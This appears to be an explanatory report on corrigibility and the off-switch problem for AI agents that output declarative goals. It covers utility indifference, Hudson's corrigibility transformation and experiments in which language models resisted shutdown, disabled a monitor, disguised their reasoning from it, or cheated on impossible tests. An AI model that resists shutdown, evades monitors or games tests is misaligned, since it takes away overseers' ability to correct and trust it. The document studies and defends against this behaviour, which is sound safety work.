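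*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person's rationality is limited, an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But designers can't add as much uncertainty as they like, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

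Uncertainty about the details of its goal may not be enough to make an agent accept correction either. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It would learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

This matters for declarative output because a goal condition doesn't express uncertainty about what the user wants. A language model may infer that an administrator who asks for 50 GB of free space might also want to keep the logs. But once the model outputs `free_space >= 50 GB`, the planner treats that condition as final. The system would have to represent the uncertainty elsewhere, for example as a rule that a person must approve any irreversible step.

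### End-states and staying in control

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that corrigibility conflicts with preferences purely over future states. An agent with such preferences compares plans only by the state of the world after they end, usually long after. It has reason to care about a stop command only if the command helps or hinders that result.

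Byrnes thinks other preferences needn't have this problem. He sketches a paperclip-making agent that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "humans will remain in control", then combines the scores. The second idea applies to the whole course of a plan, not just its end-state. A plan that took control away from people and returned it years later would satisfy "humans end up in control" but not "humans remain in control". Byrnes expects the agent to reject any plan to remove its own concern for human control, since that plan would score badly on the second idea. He accepts that the agent would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips.

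A reader pointed out in the comments on the post that earlier formal work had already gone beyond end-states, and Byrnes added a correction. In the model by Soares and colleagues, utility depends on the agent's first action, what it then observes and its second action, which together are everything that happens. Utility indifference therefore failed even though the utility covered whole histories. Any behaviour, including perfect obedience to a stop command, fits some utility function over histories, but knowing that the function exists doesn't help a designer write it down.

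Another reader asked Byrnes to define "humans remain in control" mathematically, at least for a toy world. The reader suspected that a powerful optimiser would find plans that scored well on both ideas and still had undesirable results. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, although people use them all the time. He had meant to rebut the claim that the approach was hopeless, not to present a working design. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't supply the formal condition that a planner or verifier needs to check a plan. A language model could judge without one whether a plan keeps people in control.

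A third objection was that control depends on what would happen if someone pressed the switch, even if nobody does. An agent that only prefers some histories to others may try to influence whether anyone presses it. A rule in temporal logic has the same weakness:

G (stop_requested → X agent_stopped)

This specification requires that whenever someone requests a stop, the agent has stopped at the next step. An agent can satisfy it by cutting the connection that carries the request, just as the delivery robot met its specification by parking against the door. A similar repair would require that the operator can always send a request. An engine could check this, but only for the channels in its world model.

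### A goal rebuilt to accept changes

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a method for turning almost any reward into one that gives the agent no reason to resist changes to its goal. It counts a shutdown as one such change. The construction has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse any change that arrives through an approved channel. It then has no reason to pay for some other way of blocking changes.
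2. Predict how much reward each action would eventually bring under the original goal if the agent refused changes.
3. Pay the agent that predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts or refuses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In symbols, the new reward for action a is

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and without δ if it refuses

where Q is the predicted total. The agent considers only this immediate payment. The table applies the method to the opening example, with a bonus of 0.1.

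| Choice | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and refuse a stop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disable the command and refuse | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the command and accept | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Proceed and accept a stop | 0.80 | 1.10 |

When the agent gets a bonus for being willing to accept a stop, proceeding and accepting a stop goes from its worst choice to its best. The bonus gives it no incentive to provoke a stop, because it gets the bonus even if no stop comes.

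Hudson proves that, until someone requests a change, an agent optimising the new reward does as well on the original goal as before. An extended version also discourages the agent from building other agents that resist correction, one of the requirements utility indifference failed to meet. But the extension assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents.

The method resembles MONA, except that the agent, not an overseer, estimates an action's prospects. The original goal can therefore be an end-state, even though the agent earns its reward for choosing an action.

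Hudson also separates accepting a new goal after an action from accepting an interruption during one. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only a reward that depends on the current situation and action, not on what follows, can guarantee that the agent has no reason to avoid interruptions. This result is the strongest theoretical support for judging actions. It matters most for long or dangerous actions, where waiting until the end to correct the agent could be too late.

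The proofs depend on several assumptions. The original goal must not include its own preservation. The world must respond to the agent's actions the same way whichever goal the agent has. Blocking a request must have at least some downside for the agent, since the method gives it no reason to avoid interference that has none. The agent must also actually optimise the new reward, which training may not achieve.

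Hudson tested the method in a small grid where an agent had to cross two squares to reach a target. Each square shut the agent down 90% of the time, but only one was an approved channel. Each square had a button that could disable it. In the two settings where the approved square was active, the trained agents accepted shutdown there in 89% and 92% of runs, close to the maximum. Agents trained in other ways did so less than 10% of the time. Some of those agents had no option to refuse, and 63% of them in one setting and 80% in the other pressed the button that disabled the approved channel. They had learned to interfere because it helped them reach the target, which matches the opening calculation.

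In a second experiment, the researcher gave three language models programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, which agents can pass only by cheating. The researcher told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat.

| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
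| Pass the tests; you can disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models almost stopped evading shutdown but cheated as often as before, so an agent can accept correction and still need a lot of it. The experiment changed only the prompt, not the training. It also had no group that was simply told to leave the monitor alone, so it doesn't show how much the transformation itself contributed.

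### How far the worry applies to present models

Plain instructions can make models much less likely to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and carried on in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

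This resistance fits the theory, since the models had a task to finish and a shutdown would interrupt it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. A follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers supports the simpler explanation. When the researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models no longer resisted.

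Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence that future models would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe. An agent usually has more than one goal, and one may be to respect people's wishes. If the agent in the opening example lost 0.2 by defying the operator, disabling the command would be worth only 0.75, and the agent would leave the command alone. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, but they assume that training has given the agent a broad concern for people's wishes. An agent that objected only to disabling the command could still avoid a stop by deceiving the operator.

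Thorstad also warns that some remedies reduce an agent's performance too much. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they wouldn't resist shutdown to gain time. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button and continue for five. An agent trained this way chooses the short run half the time, however many more coins the long one offers.

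### What changes when a planner pursues the goal

Soares and colleagues note that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that problems start when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown button. A planner for the full disk can't consider this because its world model contains four deletions and no stop command. It can't include disabling a stop command in a plan, or calculate that doing so would be worth 0.95. If the administrator ends the planner's process, the planner doesn't try to prevent it.

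A plan can still break the stop command by accident. If the planner's goal is to free memory by closing programs, it might close the one that receives stop requests. Designers could add a fact, `stop_channel_works`, to the world model and protect it with one of Weld and Etzioni's strict rules. They should leave out of the model how a stop would affect the plan. The planner would then have a reason to keep the channel working but could not infer that breaking it would help reach the goal.

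The language model that writes the goals is harder to limit. If the administrator cancels a plan, the model might submit the same goal again or treat the cancellation as an error to repair. It could also write a goal that requires changing the stop channel. Most models in Hudson's experiment disabled the monitor when they had the option, so designers shouldn't assume a model will never write such a goal. A separate program should hold the approved goal, reject changes that a person hasn't authorised, and refuse to restart a cancelled task. An agent with a command line lacks even the planner's limits, because it can look for the stop command itself.

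### Tools that undo manual fixes

Some reconciliation tools already reverse people's corrections, although they are not designed to preserve themselves. Kubernetes keeps a declared number of copies of a program running. If an engineer deletes a faulty copy, Kubernetes starts another. Argo CD, a related tool, compares a Kubernetes system with declarations stored in Git, a version control system. When Argo CD's self-heal setting is on, it also reverses changes people make directly to the running system.

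Suppose a program starts sending customers' data to the wrong people. An engineer shuts it down by setting the number of copies to zero, but the declaration in Git still specifies five. Argo CD restores the five copies, and the leak resumes. If the engineer sets the number to zero in Git instead, Argo CD shuts the program down and keeps it off.

Argo CD therefore resists changes to the world but accepts changes to its goal. The agent in the opening calculation would have a reason to guard its goal too, because a new goal would stop it from achieving the old one. Argo CD does nothing to protect the old declaration because it doesn't predict what the engineer will do or compare the value of being stopped with the value of continuing.

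Even so, making a correction can be confusing. Engineers can turn off self-heal, but many companies also keep Argo CD's own settings in Git, where another part of Argo CD controls them. If an engineer turns self-heal off by hand, that part may turn it back on. The engineer then has to change the setting in Git or tell the controlling part to ignore it. In an emergency, this may take longer than the original fix, particularly if a colleague has to approve every change to Git. Companies that use self-heal need a quick way to change the declaration or pause the tool, and should practise using it.

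### Which corrections each format makes easy

The two formats suit different kinds of correction.

| Correction | List of actions | Declared goal with an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all work | Halt the program that runs the list | Halt the engine, since it may redo a change that someone reverses |
| Rule out one step | Delete a line | Add a constraint and plan again |
| Change the aim | Write a new list | Edit the goal |
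| Repair something by hand | The repair stays until a later command changes it | A reconciliation tool may undo the repair |
| Make a correction last | Repeat it for every new list | Keep it in the declaration |

A list of actions works well for quick, local corrections, but lasting corrections are better made in a declaration of the end-state, provided the person can edit it and the engine reads the new version.

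Many corrections come partway through a task. If the administrator stops the disk agent after it has cleared the cache, the remaining actions on its list may no longer suit what they want. If the agent stated a goal instead, they can amend it and have the planner start again from the current state. Neither format can restore logs the agent has already deleted, so the administrator has to correct an irreversible step before it runs.

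An agent may need a plan to stop safely. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent in charge of a building site might endanger people nearby if it abandoned its machines the moment someone pressed the shutdown button. A crane holding a load, for example, should lower it first. The operator therefore needs a stop command that describes a safe end-state, such as "all loads on the ground and all engines off", and a way to cut the power if the agent does anything else.
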